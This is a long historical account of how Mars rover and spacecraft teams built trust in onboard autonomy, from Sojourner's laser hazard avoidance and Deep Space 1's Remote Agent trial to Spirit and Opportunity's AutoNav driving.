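# How Mars rover teams came to trust onboard autonomy, 1997 to 2026

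## How a Mars rover is run from Earth, and what it means to trust its software

A Mars rover is a wheeled robot that carries cameras and scientific instruments across the Martian surface. NASA has landed five: Sojourner in 1997, the twins Spirit and Opportunity in 2004, Curiosity in 2012 and Perseverance in 2021. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in Pasadena, California, which the California Institute of Technology manages for NASA, built all five and has run them from Earth. China landed its own rover, Zhurong, in May 2021.

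People on Earth still choose where a rover goes and what it looks for. Onboard software has taken over some of the work that engineers used to do by hand, such as steering around rocks, measuring how far the rover has really moved, and picking out rocks to study. On Perseverance, a program has also set the timing of each task since October 2023. By December 2025 it had run the rover for more than 700 sols (Martian days, each about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day), according to Chien (2026), in *Trusted AI on Mars*.

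### The daily command cycle

A radio signal takes between 8 and 42 minutes to travel to Mars and back, depending on the planets' positions, so drivers on Earth can't steer a rover there by joystick. The Soviet Union steered its Lunokhod rovers that way over more than 40 kilometers in the 1970s, but those were on the Moon, where the delay is short. At its top speed of 4.2 centimeters a second, Perseverance would travel between 20 and 106 meters after sending a picture before it could receive the driver's response.

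Antenna schedules make it hard to drive a rover in short hops, waiting for a new picture after each one. Maimone (2009), in *Planetary Rover Systems*, explains that scheduling on the Deep Space Network, the dishes NASA uses to communicate with distant spacecraft, nominally allows one command transmission a day. So the team normally sends one set of commands per sol, which has to cover everything the rover will do until the next set arrives.

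The cycle begins when a rover transmits images and readings at the end of its sol. It cannot send everything, so engineers rank the data in advance, putting fault messages and pictures of the ground around the rover's final position first. On Perseverance, an analyst then gives a "Go" or "No-Go" for further driving, a step that Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues (2023) describe in detail in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*. The analyst checks whether any fault stopped the last drive early, whether all six wheels are on the ground, and whether the new images show a hazard near or under the rover. More detailed questions about the drive can wait a day if the rover ended up somewhere safe.

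Meanwhile the scientists decide what they want the rover to do. On Spirit and Opportunity, as SpaceNews reported, they compared priorities, split into smaller teams to work out the details, and then met the engineers for two hours to settle what the rover could do. The usual argument was whether to stay at a rock or move on. Engineers called rover planners then wrote the driving and arm commands. Others combined these with the instrument commands, checked the whole package and sent it to the rover. JPL designed the process to take 18 hours or less, according to Tech Briefs. The rover carries out the commands during its day, and the team finds out how they went when the next batch of data arrives.

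Engineers say that a step has the "ground in the loop" when it has to wait for people on Earth to see data and send new commands. These waits slow the rover's progress because the two planets' days drift out of step. When the rover's afternoon data reaches California after the planning shift has ended, a team that insists on seeing the rover's final position can command a drive only every other sol. Weekends cause a similar gap. Perseverance's team moved to planning five days a week, so a Friday plan typically covers three sols, and the team plans the second and third without having seen the ground where the rover will start.

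Even the most closely supervised drive leaves some choices to the rover. Spirit and Opportunity received sequences of instructions that could include conditions. For example, a sequence could tell the rover to take another 30-centimeter step if it was still more than 1.3 meters from the target rock, and otherwise to go on to the next instruction. Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone (2007), in *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, compare writing a sequence to writing a program. Such sequences differ from autonomy proper in who wrote the rules and when. A rover planner could change a sequence within a day to a week of meeting new terrain. A change to the flight software, the code that runs on the rover itself, took months to a year to write, test and install, so planners using it had to rely on rules written long before the rover reached the terrain.

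### The people, and why they are cautious

Perseverance's mission managers oversee five operations teams, which cover science, instruments, engineering, robotics and the ground data systems. *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that the robotics team had about 50 members in 2022, and that most of them also worked part time on other jobs, such as writing or testing flight software. A rover planner with doubts about a piece of software may therefore share an office with its author, or be its author, which is rare among users of automation.

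*First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations* (Verma, Hartman and colleagues, 2022) describes three groups working at the same time, one that plans a few sols ahead, one that writes the current sol's commands and one that evaluates the sol just finished. Operators of the rock-sampling system rotate through all three groups on consecutive days, so that the person who planned a sample is on shift when the result comes down and can help if the sampling failed.

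At least two rover planners work on each drive, with one building the command sequence and the other advising. They drive a simulated rover over a three-dimensional model of the terrain, sometimes up to 20 times for a complicated move, as Astronomy's *How Mars rover drivers navigate the Red Planet* (2021) reported. Before sending the commands, they also check them against the mission's flight rules, restrictions meant to keep operators from putting the rover into an unsafe state.

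This care is necessary because each rover is a single vehicle that nobody can repair. Maimone's slides include the line "There is no kill switch." An engineer testing a robot on Earth can press a button when it heads for a ditch, but a Mars rover has to stop itself, so engineers program it to stop early and wait for instructions. An unnecessary stop usually means losing the rest of that sol's drive, whereas a missed hazard could end the mission. Limits set with that in mind will cause many unnecessary stops.

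Lost sols are expensive too. Scott Maxwell, who drove Spirit and Opportunity, told Astronomy that ruining one sol wastes about $4 million, as much as an engineer earning $100,000 a year makes in 40 years. His estimate is rough, but it conveys how the job feels to someone responsible for a command sequence. One bad drive can waste far more than one sol. In 2005 Opportunity buried its wheels in a sand ripple, and the team needed five weeks to get it out.

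Scientists are under a different pressure, because driving takes time away from measurements and a cautious "No-Go" can lose them a sol of work. They have reason to want faster driving, but also to fear the software that makes it possible, because losing the rover would end its measurements.

### Computers and testbeds

How much a rover can do on its own depends partly on its computer, and rover computers are slow by ordinary standards. The table uses figures from Rankin and colleagues. Stereo pixels are the points in a pair of left and right images for which the software calculates a distance, much as people judge distance with two eyes. A step is the short distance a rover drives between one look at the terrain and the next.

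| Rover | Landing year | Processor speed | Stereo pixels processed per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sojourner | 1997 | 2 MHz | 20 |
| Spirit and Opportunity | 2004 | 20 MHz | 10,000–50,000 |
| Curiosity | 2012 | 133 MHz | 40,000–200,000 |
| Perseverance | 2021 | 133 MHz, plus a second 133 MHz computer with an image-processing chip | 240,000–1,200,000 |

Perseverance's main processor is no faster than Curiosity's, but a second computer and its chip, which do little except process images, let the rover drive with fewer pauses. Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity each paused for about two minutes per step when they navigated for themselves, while Perseverance typically does not pause unless it has to turn its wheels.

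Before new software reaches a rover, engineers run it on testbeds, which range from pure simulation to a complete vehicle. For Perseverance, the quickest is the Workstation Testset, a software simulation of the rover that runs six times faster than real time and that many engineers can use at once. The Mission System Testbed has two real rover computers but no motors, and is better than the simulation for testing timing and heating. The Vehicle System Test Bed is a full-size twin of Perseverance that drives around the Mars Yard, a field of red dirt and rocks at JPL, alongside Curiosity's twin, MAGGIE. JPL named Perseverance's twin OPTIMISM after the test team's motto, "No optimism allowed", according to JPL's *NASA Readies Perseverance Mars Rover's Earthly Twin* (2020). Engineers call this work verification and validation. Verification checks whether the software meets its written requirements,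 and validation checks whether it does what the mission needs.

The people who operate the rover need testing as well. *The Verification & Validation of the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* describes pre-landing rehearsals of the whole ground operation, which revealed problems that tests of the separate parts had missed. In one rehearsal, described in The Planetary Society's *Practicing Mars 2020 rover operations, on Earth*, scientists received an invented sol's worth of data shortly after seven in the morning and had to plan the next sol from it.

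Testing on Earth has limits. OPTIMISM draws its power through a cord and needs cooling in the Californian summer, while the real rover needs heating on Mars. The engineers who built Perseverance's sampling system used a separate rig to test it under Martian conditions (Megivern, Duffy and colleagues, 2022, *Simulating Mars*). Terrain is harder to copy than air or temperature. On sol 399, Spirit's wheels turned without moving it forward on a 16-degree slope. A few meters further on, it lost only 20% of its forward motion to slipping on a steeper slope that looked no different.

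So the last stage of testing happens on Mars. Before mission teams use a new capability routinely, they try it on the real rover in a planned test called a first-time activity. Perseverance's self-driving software went through something like this in late 2021, when the team let it build maps of sand ripples to check their quality. The full capability, in which the software also steers by its maps, followed early the next year on ground the rover had already crossed.

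### What counts as trust

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that some agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behavior that may follow. An operator may trust a machine but still leave it off because switching it on takes too long or brings too little benefit.

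Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They call trust that exceeds those abilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They add that trust may apply to a particular function, which fits rovers well. Spirit's software could detect a large rock but could not recognize soft sand from its appearance, so a sensible rover planner would have trusted it to detect large rocks but not soft sand.

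Parasuraman and Riley (1997) define misuse as overreliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation failed and the crew did not intervene. Their example of disuse is paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers. A rover that stops needlessly is also raising a false alarm, and a team that has lost several sols that way has a reason to go back to steering by hand.

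A rover team's trust in a capability is best judged by what the team does. Nobody surveyed rover planners' attitudes year by year from 1997, but their actions are much better documented, because JPL engineers published how far each rover drove in each mode and what went wrong. A team trusts a capability when it uses that capability even though another method is available, when it removes restrictions it had placed on the capability, and when it does not return to the old method after a fault.

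Staying with a capability after a fault is probably the most telling of these, since a fault gives the team a fresh reason for doubt, but it can still mislead. According to JPL slides on the introduction of Perseverance's onboard scheduler, going back to the old way of planning would have meant keeping two sets of tools and procedures indefinitely, with more room for mistakes. A team might therefore keep the new software partly because going back was awkward. The same slides list scheduler functions that the mission never intends to switch on. Leaving a function off may mean only that nobody needed it.

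### Rival explanations

According to JPL, the use of onboard autonomy grew because engineers earned operators' trust by testing it. Parjan and Gaines (2024), who tested the onboard scheduler, write in *In OBP We Trust* that such trust is "earned through thorough flight software verification and validation". A JPL presentation (2025) describes building trust as a process that runs from a system's conception to its deployment. Both sources come from people who built or tested the software, and neither measures how the testing changed operators' minds. If they are right, teams should have expanded their use of a capability roughly in step with the evidence from successful trials, even when nothing else about the rover had changed.

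A simpler explanation is that autonomous driving used more of the rover's time and energy. On Spirit and Opportunity, a directed drive, along a path that people had chosen, could cover 124 meters an hour. AutoNav, the software that detects hazards and picks its own path, covered between 10 and 36. Energy and temperature usually limited driving to an hour and a half to two hours per sol. Slow driving also used more energy over the same distance, because the computer and other electronics drew power the whole time. AutoNav's advantage was that it saved work on Earth. In the first months, planners often needed up to 10 hours to write a directed drive of 20 to 40 meters, though later they could write one of more than 100 meters in two to four. Biesiadecki and colleagues saw a choice between minutes on Mars and hours of engineers' work, and rover time was usually what ran out. A planner could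 therefore choose a directed drive without distrusting AutoNav. If this explanation is right, use of AutoNav should jump when the software gets faster, whatever its record.

Sometimes, too, a team had little choice. On sol 109, Spirit's planners wanted it to continue over a local horizon 50 meters away, onto ground that no image showed. No person could pick a safe path there, so AutoNav was the only way to use the remaining time and energy. The planners could have stopped the rover at the horizon and lost the rest of the drive, and Biesiadecki and colleagues write that going on called for a high degree of confidence in the software. Necessity can therefore explain why a team tried something, but not why it thought the risk acceptable. Wheel damage also put pressure on teams, and on Curiosity it worked against autonomous driving.

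The share of driving done autonomously does not by itself show how much rover teams trusted the software. AutoNav accounted for less than 7% of the distance on Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity together, and for about 95% during Perseverance's dash across its crater floor in spring 2022. By then the software had a record on similar ground, the rover no longer had to make two-minute pauses, and the scientists were impatient to reach an ancient river delta more than 5 kilometers away. Slowness could also explain why autonomous driving stayed rare on Curiosity despite its faster processor, because its engineers had it process more images at each step and the pause stayed at about two minutes.

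## Sojourner and the first onboard AI experiments, 1997 to 2003

Sojourner was the first spacecraft with software that could steer it around obstacles. It weighed 11.5 kilograms and rode to Mars aboard Pathfinder, a stationary lander that relayed its commands and photographed it with stereo cameras. Pathfinder's managers did not want the rover to endanger the main mission, and NASA's *MFEX Rover System and Operations Overview* (1996) lists minimal impact on the project's cost and risk among the rover's requirements. The rover's primary mission was to last seven sols, mainly within 10 meters of the lander. It operated for 83 sols, until the lander lost contact with Earth, probably because the lander's battery failed.

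### How Sojourner avoided hazards

Morrison and Nguyen explain in *On-Board Software for the Mars Pathfinder Microrover* that Sojourner had too little electrical power to run its drive motors and radio at the same time. Its processor was far too slow to build a detailed map from stereo images, so the engineers used five infrared lasers to project stripes of light onto the ground ahead, and two cameras at the front photographed them. On flat ground, each stripe appears at a known place in the image. A rock or a hole shifts the stripe, and the software calculated the height of the ground from the size of the shift. It looked for the stripes on only a few lines of each image, which gave about 20 height measurements per stop.

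To send the rover somewhere, a driver on Earth opened a three-dimensional picture of the terrain, moved an icon of the rover to each place it should pass through, and clicked. Each click produced a "Go to Waypoint" command. Wilcox and Nguyen (1997), in *Sojourner on Mars and Lessons Learned for Future Planetary Rovers*, describe what the rover did with it:

1. It drove forward by the radius of one wheel, about 6.5 centimeters, and stopped.
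2. It scanned the ground with the lasers and built a small height map.
3. The software checked the map for three kinds of hazard. Missing measurements close to the rover suggested a drop-off. A large difference in height between neighboring points suggested a rock or a hole, and a still larger one between the highest and lowest points suggested a steep slope.
4. If the software found a hazard, the rover turned on the spot, scanned again, and kept turning the same way until it found a gap. Turning only one way kept it from swinging back and forth between two rocks.
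5. If the gap was wider than the rover's turning circle, the rover drove straight until the obstacle was beside it, then curved back toward the waypoint.

For a narrower gap, the rover used a maneuver the engineers named "thread the needle". It drove along the center line between the two hazards until it had room to turn around. If it met another obstacle first, it backed straight out and looked for a different gap. The engineers also had the rover curve toward its waypoint, because turning on the spot to face the waypoint could trap it in a dead end among the rocks.

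While the rover was driving, the software also monitored tilt, motor currents and the bumpers, and it ended the drive if a reading passed its limit. Operators could loosen or tighten the limits by setting a risk level, and could also allow the rover to back up, turn and try again after such a fault. Once every vehicle length, the rover sent a radio signal to the lander. If no answer came, it reversed by half its length and tried again.

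### When the drivers used it

The system worked on Mars, where Sojourner used waypoint commands to cross ground with rocks and drop-offs on sols 24 and 33. But the rover drove on only 49 sols, covered about 100 meters in total, and stayed within 10 meters of the lander.

*Experiences with operations and autonomy of the Mars Pathfinder Microrover* (Mishkin, Morrison and colleagues, 1998) describes Sojourner's operation as "supervised autonomous control", in which people set the goal locations each day and the rover found a safe way to them. According to Biesiadecki and colleagues, who later worked on Spirit and Opportunity, the same paper reports that the operators greatly underused the rover's autonomy, partly because they were cautious about operations in general.

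Caution was only part of the reason, and the driving record suggests others. Sojourner rolled off its ramp onto nearly empty ground in clear view of the lander's cameras. For the first 12 sols the drivers mostly used low-level commands, such as a turn through a given angle or a "Move" of a given distance. A Move ran without laser scanning, and Wilcox and Nguyen considered it useful for short drives over ground the operator could see clearly. After those 12 sols, drivers used waypoint commands when they thought the rover might encounter rocks or a drop-off.

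This was a sensible way to divide the work, because a person looking at the lander's pictures knew far more about the next two meters than the rover could learn from 20 points. Hazard avoidance therefore added little on open ground. Leaving it off would count as disuse only where rocks were in the way and the drivers still steered by hand or stayed put. Wilcox and Nguyen do not say how many meters the rover drove in each mode, so "greatly underused" rests on the judgment of people who ran the mission. They were well placed to judge, though, and several of them had written the software.

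Speed greatly limited autonomous driving on later rovers, but it probably mattered less for Sojourner. Maimone gives Sojourner's normal speed without hazard checks as 14 meters an hour, so it could drive two meters in less than ten minutes. Even a much slower autonomous drive would have fit into a sol.

The drivers had better reason to doubt the rover's estimate of its heading. Sojourner tracked its position by counting wheel turns and measuring changes of heading with a gyroscope, and the gyroscope drifted. The heading estimate was wrong by 6.8% on average, and most drives ended to the right of the rover's estimated position. Engineers had noticed the drift in tests on Earth, but no other gyroscope small enough was on the market. Tests after the mission suggested that electrical noise from the rover's power converters had made the drift much worse.

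Each evening the lander photographed the rover, and the next day the driver corrected its estimated position, so errors did not build up from sol to sol. But errors within a sol could still take the rover to the wrong place, even if it avoided every rock. Choosing waypoints became slow, especially when the rover had to place its spectrometer against a particular rock. After sol 49 the operators switched off the gyroscope, and the rover used its wheels to measure turns. Waypoint drives then combined straight lines with turns on the spot, a maneuver the designers had avoided for fear of dead ends.

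Morrison and Nguyen wrote that perhaps the biggest complaint in testing before launch was that the rover "sometimes thinks too much". When engineers removed a part and forgot to tell the software to ignore it, the software overrode their commands. They expected to be well practiced at working with it by landing.

### Remote Agent takes over a spacecraft

Two years later, engineers gave software control of much more than steering. NASA flew Deep Space 1, a probe with an ion engine, to test new technology, including Remote Agent, a program from JPL and NASA's Ames Research Center. Operators normally send a probe a list of timed commands, but Remote Agent took goals instead. Its only two goals for the flight were to spend an hour a day working out the probe's orbit and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

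*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes three parts that worked together. One was a planner, which turned goals into a schedule using a model of the spacecraft that contained rules such as "the camera must point at an asteroid to photograph it". Working out the orbit required pictures of asteroids, so the planner got a list of targets from the navigation software, scheduled the pictures, and added the turns needed to aim the camera. A typical plan had 15 to 25 activities and took 50 to 90 minutes to compute.

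The second part, the executive, broke each task into commands and sent them one at a time. The third, Livingstone, diagnosed faults by comparing sensor readings with the model's predictions. If the probe was pointing slightly off target, for example, Livingstone could infer that one of a pair of thruster valves had stuck shut. It could not identify which one, but it could recommend a control mode that worked in either case.

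Remote Agent controlled the ion engine, the camera, the probe's orientation and some power switches, and it worked with the existing navigation software. Because a real failure might not occur during the trial, the team simulated failures by feeding it false sensor readings. As a safeguard, a single command from Earth or from the probe's ordinary fault protection could shut Remote Agent off completely.

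### Testing against a deadline

The team had planned to run the software twice in flight, first for 12 hours on a plan made on the ground, to build the project's confidence, and then for six days to test everything. In March 1999 the project's managers limited thrusting to 12 hours because the probe had to stay on course for an asteroid encounter in July. The team compressed the six-day run into two days.

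The shorter schedule was harder to plan because it left no slack between activities, and the planner sometimes searched until it ran out of time. Remote Agent might have to replan at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days, far too many to test. The engineers worked out 25 moments when the shape of the plan would change and ran 88 tests around them. They found two new bugs and calculated that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of possible start times. They wrote a procedure for that case and went ahead.

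From January 1999, a review board had to approve every change to the code. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten, because each fix altered a system that had already passed its tests, and repeating those tests took too long. On one of the realistic testbeds, the team could run only ten tests in four weeks. The board often preferred to leave a known bug in place and restrict the flight plan so that the bug would not matter.

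Then an unrelated fault put the probe into safe mode on May 6, and recovery took about a week. The managers also took back a later week to prepare for the asteroid. With only the week of May 17 left, they agreed to skip the 12-hour run and start with the two-day one. Bernard and colleagues call this strong evidence that the project already had confidence in the software. It is some evidence, but the decision was also partly due to the lack of time, since a cautious first run would have taken time from the more important two-day trial.

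### The fault in flight

Remote Agent began its run on Monday, May 17. Its first plan was correct, but the planner tried and abandoned many more options than it had in a supposedly identical test the day before, which worried the team. The cause was harmless. The file of asteroid targets on the probe differed from the one on the testbed, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem. Bernard and colleagues admit that their discomfort was "a surprising mirror" of what critics of autonomy had been saying.

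Around seven the next morning, Pacific time, the engineers noticed that Remote Agent had not shut down the ion engine when it should have. The probe was healthy and in no apparent danger. Remote Agent sent Earth a record of every message between its parts, so the team could see that the program was still running but had stopped carrying out its plan, rather than missing one command. They sent it low-level commands to collect more information, then stopped the experiment. They estimated that they had met 70% of their objectives.

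They found the cause by late that afternoon. Two threads, parts of the executive that ran at the same time, could enter the same piece of code together because the programmers had left out the protection that lets only one in at a time. If the threads ran in an unlucky order, each waited for a signal from the other and neither could continue, a fault called a deadlock. That order had never occurred in thousands of runs on the ground.

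More testing of the same kind might well have missed the deadlock again. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes a different method, model checking, in which a program explores the possible orders of events in a simplified version of the software. Early in development, researchers used it to find five timing errors that the developers agreed testing would not have found. After the flight, a group working independently of the repair effort isolated a suspicious piece of code and used model checking to expose the deadlock, which had the same form as one of the five errors found two years earlier.

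### The second run

The team wrote a patch and, in about ten hours overnight, built and tested a new six-hour scenario to cover the remaining 30% of the objectives. On Wednesday the project's managers accepted the scenario but rejected the patch because they thought it had not been tested enough. They preferred to fly with a known flaw that had appeared once in thousands of runs than to risk unknown flaws in new code. The engineers prepared a procedure for reaching most of the objectives even if the deadlock happened again.

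The earlier problem did not recur on Friday, May 21, but a sensor message was lost between the probe's regular software and Remote Agent, and Remote Agent's estimate of the ion engine's state became wrong. The team never found out why the message was lost. The error did no harm, and the run finished.

Two days later, Rayman (1999) reported in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* that the tests had met all their planned objectives, and JPL said the same in its press release. That was accurate, but the objectives were a list of functions to demonstrate, such as planning on board, replanning after a failure and recovering from a fault. A program could demonstrate every function and still deadlock within a day. Remote Agent was active for about 44 hours across both runs, which was too short to show how often it would fail in routine use.

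### Why a good trial did not lead to routine use

Deep Space 1's managers were almost as cautious as Sojourner's drivers, and they had refused the patch. But flying Remote Agent was one of the probe's objectives, whereas Sojourner's drivers usually wanted to reach a rock and had a simpler way of getting there. The managers could also accept the risk of a second run because the probe had stayed safe, the engineers knew what had gone wrong, and the run would last only six hours.

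Persuading a science mission to rely on such software was a separate problem. In 1997 the Remote Agent team asked David Lehman, Deep Space 1's project manager, what would convince a future manager to adopt it. Lehman replied with questions, including how it would make the manager's life easier and how anyone would test it when ordinary flight software was already hard to test. After the flight, the team argued that Remote Agent could lower operating costs and reduce delays, but conceded that the flight had confirmed the difficulty of testing it. They still had no method for describing how it would behave in new situations, and building a goal list for it was a "black art" that only one or two people had mastered.

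They had spent about $8 million, and by early 2000 they were rewriting the planner and the diagnosis program in a more common programming language. Other NASA groups were trying out prototypes. Of the onboard planners listed in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Reich and Chien, 2025), the first in operational use, rather than in a demonstration, ran on the Earth-orbiting satellite Earth Observing One from 2003 to 2017. Perseverance's planner, the first on a Mars rover, came 20 years after that one started.

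Autonomous driving was adopted sooner. Wilcox and Nguyen pointed out that the next rovers would have no lander nearby to photograph them each evening and would have to cover hundreds of meters per sol with much less help from people. They called for a better gyroscope, a sensor to find the direction of the sun, and software to map the terrain.

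## Spirit and Opportunity: choosing when to let the rover steer, 2004 to 2010

Spirit and Opportunity landed on opposite sides of Mars in January 2004, Spirit in Gusev Crater and Opportunity on a plain called Meridiani Planum. NASA wanted each rover to work for 90 sols and drive at least 600 meters. AutoNav had to average 35 meters an hour over ground about as rocky as the Viking 1 landing site. Rover planners could use it for all, part or none of a drive, and several of them later wrote papers explaining how they chose.

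### How AutoNav picked a path

AutoNav used a method called GESTALT, short for Grid-based Estimation of Surface Traversability Applied to Local Terrain. Biesiadecki and colleagues describe its cycle:

1. The rover photographed the ground ahead with a pair of cameras, and the software shrank each picture to 256 by 256 pixels to save computing time.
2. The software matched points between the left and right pictures to calculate distances, threw out doubtful matches and sorted the rest into a map of 20-centimeter squares. Spirit's map covered 10 by 10 meters and Opportunity's 12 by 12.
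3. Around each square, it fitted a flat disc 2.6 meters wide to the measured points. A disc of that size covers the ground under the whole rover, including the solar panels, whichever way the rover faces.
4. It measured the tilt of the disc, the roughness of the ground (how far the points lay from the disc on average) and the largest step in height. Typical limits were 20 degrees, 7 centimeters and 20 centimeters.
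5. It converted each measurement into a "goodness" value, a whole number from 0 to 255, and kept the lowest of the three as the square's rating.
6. It laid dozens of possible paths over the map and added up the ratings of the squares that each path crossed. It then favored paths that led toward the goal and needed little change in steering.
7. It picked the path with the best score. If even that score was too low, the rover photographed the ground in the opposite direction and the software tried again. If it still found no acceptable path, the drive ended.
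8. Otherwise the rover drove a short way along the path, normally 50 centimeters, and the cycle began again.

Suppose a disc tilts by 10 degrees and has 1 centimeter of roughness and a 15-centimeter step. These are half of the tilt limit, a seventh of the roughness limit and three quarters of the step limit. On a scale from 255 on flat ground to 0 at the limit, they score about 128, 219 and 64. The software kept the lowest score, so the square would be rated 64, and level, smooth ground could not make up for a tall rock.

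The early version of AutoNav compared 48 paths in each cycle, made up of 23 forward arcs, 23 backward arcs and a turn on the spot in either direction. A later version compared 96. *The Mars Exploration Rover Surface Mobility Flight Software* (Biesiadecki and Maimone, 2006) lists "could not find a safe path" among the faults that leave a rover safe but short of its goal, separately from faults such as excessive tilt, which mean the rover is already in trouble. So when AutoNav could not find a safe path, the team usually lost only driving distance.

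The software was too cautious at first. The original version looked for 20-centimeter steps anywhere within the 2.6-meter disc, so it treated the gap between two tall rocks as blocked if they were less than 2.6 meters apart. It also treated gentle mounds, about the shape of a baseball pitcher's mound, as obstacles. JPL's engineers had found the problem with mounds in field tests before landing and had fixed it. But the fault did not endanger the rovers, so the mission kept the older software for the first three months, much as Deep Space 1's managers had preferred a known flaw to a new patch. The corrected version reached both rovers in April 2004. It also let them drive several steps without taking new photographs when the existing map showed that the ground ahead was safe.

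Opportunity needed another change soon after landing. The soil at Meridiani is so fine that the wide-angle hazard cameras, mounted low on the rover's body, recorded almost no detail that the software could match between left and right pictures. Engineers switched AutoNav to the navigation cameras on the mast, which resolve finer detail but have a much narrower view. Opportunity could then check the path straight ahead but had less information for steering around obstacles, which mattered little on a plain with almost no rocks.

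### What the speed difference meant

GESTALT's main drawback was its slowness. Maimone, Johnson and colleagues report in *Autonomous Navigation Results from the Mars Exploration Rover (MER) Mission* that a cycle typically took about 70 seconds of computing in the early months. Driving 50 centimeters at the usual 3.75 centimeters a second took another 13 seconds, so the rover stood still for more than four fifths of an autonomous drive. Its net speed was about 0.6 centimeters a second, or 22 meters an hour. JPL had required 35 meters an hour, which AutoNav reached only on easy ground after the April update.

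Visual odometry, which measures the rover's true motion by comparing successive pictures, was slower still, and the two together were slowest of all. The rovers' solar panels supplied enough energy for at most four hours of driving per sol, though other activities and the cold usually cut this to two hours or less. At the top speeds that Biesiadecki and colleagues published, the distances come to:

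| Driving mode | Top speed (meters per hour) | Distance in four hours | Distance in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | 124 | 496 m | 248 m |
| AutoNav, easy ground | 36 | 144 m | 72 m |
| Visual odometry | 10 | 40 m | 20 m |
| AutoNav with visual odometry | 6 | 24 m | 12 m |

Planners could not have directed a 496-meter drive, because they had to see the ground first. On Spirit's plain they could plan about 70 meters at most, and 40 to 50 was more typical. Beyond that distance, their pictures no longer reliably showed rocks big enough to stop the rover, and a slight rise could hide several meters of ground behind it. Opportunity's planners could initially plan more than 100 meters because its terrain had so few rocks.

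### Several modes in one drive

The planners directed the rover as far as they could see, then let AutoNav drive for the remaining time. With two hours available, the rover could cover 70 directed meters in 34 minutes at top speed, then about 52 meters with AutoNav in the other 86 minutes, for a total of roughly 122 meters. AutoNav alone would have covered 72 meters. Spirit's longest drive in those months, on sol 125, was 124 meters, and AutoNav steered for half of it.

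This order also matched the information available. Planners on Earth had good pictures of the first stretch and could plan it well, whereas AutoNav would only have repeated their work at a third of the speed. They had nothing to plan with beyond the edge of those pictures, but AutoNav could image that ground from a few meters away when the rover got there. AutoNav mostly extended drives that people had begun, and the alternative to switching it on was usually stopping early.

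When AutoNav ran out of time on a plains drive, the rover turned to a heading that suited its antenna. If the scientists wanted to use the arm the next day, the rover also took a picture of the ground ahead, drove another 50 to 100 centimeters and took a second picture. The planners needed the first picture because no camera could see the ground beneath the arm once the rover was standing over it. They could not predict where AutoNav would finish, or be sure that this last short drive would be safe, so they made it a "guarded" move, in which people chose the path but the software could cancel it if the map showed a hazard. On sol 147 such a check kept Spirit from driving into a rock.

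Opportunity's drives had an extra stage. Its main hazards were small craters and shallow dips rather than rocks. After April 2004 the planners could set limits on the angles of its suspension, so that it stopped if a wheel dropped into a hole they had not seen. They directed the first 30 to 60 meters with loose limits, added a "bonus" stretch with tighter ones, and finished with AutoNav. They could also program the rover to back up several meters if the suspension check stopped it, then continue with AutoNav, which could detect holes. In February 2005 Opportunity covered 390 meters over three sols without new commands from Earth, and people had directed only the first 106 meters. One of those sols included 109 meters of autonomous driving, a record that Perseverance broke in April 2023, according to Robotics Center's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026).

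Slopes required a different mix of driving modes, because a rover that slips downhill needs visual odometry to track its position. Running AutoNav and visual odometry together was too slow for normal use, so planners used visual odometry alone, marked known obstacles as "keep-out zones", and had the rover stop if it came too close to one. On sol 436, Spirit drove 1.5 meters as directed and half a meter in guarded mode. It then climbed 19 meters with visual odometry between rocks that the planners had marked, slipping by as much as 87%. It drove the last 10.5 meters with AutoNav, over ground that a ridge had hidden from the planners.

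Drives on the slopes of Spirit's hills took planners much more work than drives on the plain. They wrote 200 to 500 commands to cover 10 to 15 meters on the slopes, compared with 70 to 120 commands for 70 to 90 meters on the plain.

### What people still had to judge

GESTALT measured only the shape of the ground, so it could not detect soft sand, such as the ripple that trapped Opportunity in 2005. Planners could often tell sandy slopes from rocky ones in pictures, and they avoided the sandy ones or added checks for slip. But pictures could be misleading, as on Spirit's 16-degree slope.

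People also had to choose the route. The software's map ended a few meters from the rover, so it could steer into a dead end that a planner would have seen from far away. Even when AutoNav would be steering, planners usually placed the waypoints to avoid the worst ground. The software could also be too cautious. Maimone, Biesiadecki and colleagues write in *Surface Navigation and Mobility Intelligence on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, their summary of the first 21 months, that planners could "very often" drive safely through places the software rated unsafe, because it treated the whole rover as a disc.

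Spirit's drive planners had rules of thumb for when to hand control to AutoNav, according to *Mars Exploration Rover Surface Operations* by Leger, Trebi-Ollennu and colleagues. If a rise hid a meter of ground or less, they assumed the hidden ground was as safe as the ground around it and drove across. If it hid more, they either steered around the hidden ground or used AutoNav to cross it. Mission managers had to approve any drive on a slope steeper than 25 degrees.

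On sol 109, Leger and colleagues sent Spirit over the horizon at Missoula Crater, their first long drive into ground that nobody had seen. AutoNav had kept the rover safe until then, and they knew that it erred on the side of caution, but they still describe "a nerve-wracking wait" for the pictures taken at the end of the drive. The pictures showed tracks curving around several large rocks on a 10-degree slope.

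On sol 108, the sol before this drive if JPL's papers have the dates right, Spirit spent 105 minutes and 47 steps trying to get around a cluster of rocks and never reached its goal. The planners sent it over the horizon anyway. AutoNav had gotten stuck behind rocks but had not driven into one, and the planners' decision makes sense if they considered a collision the more serious risk on unseen ground.

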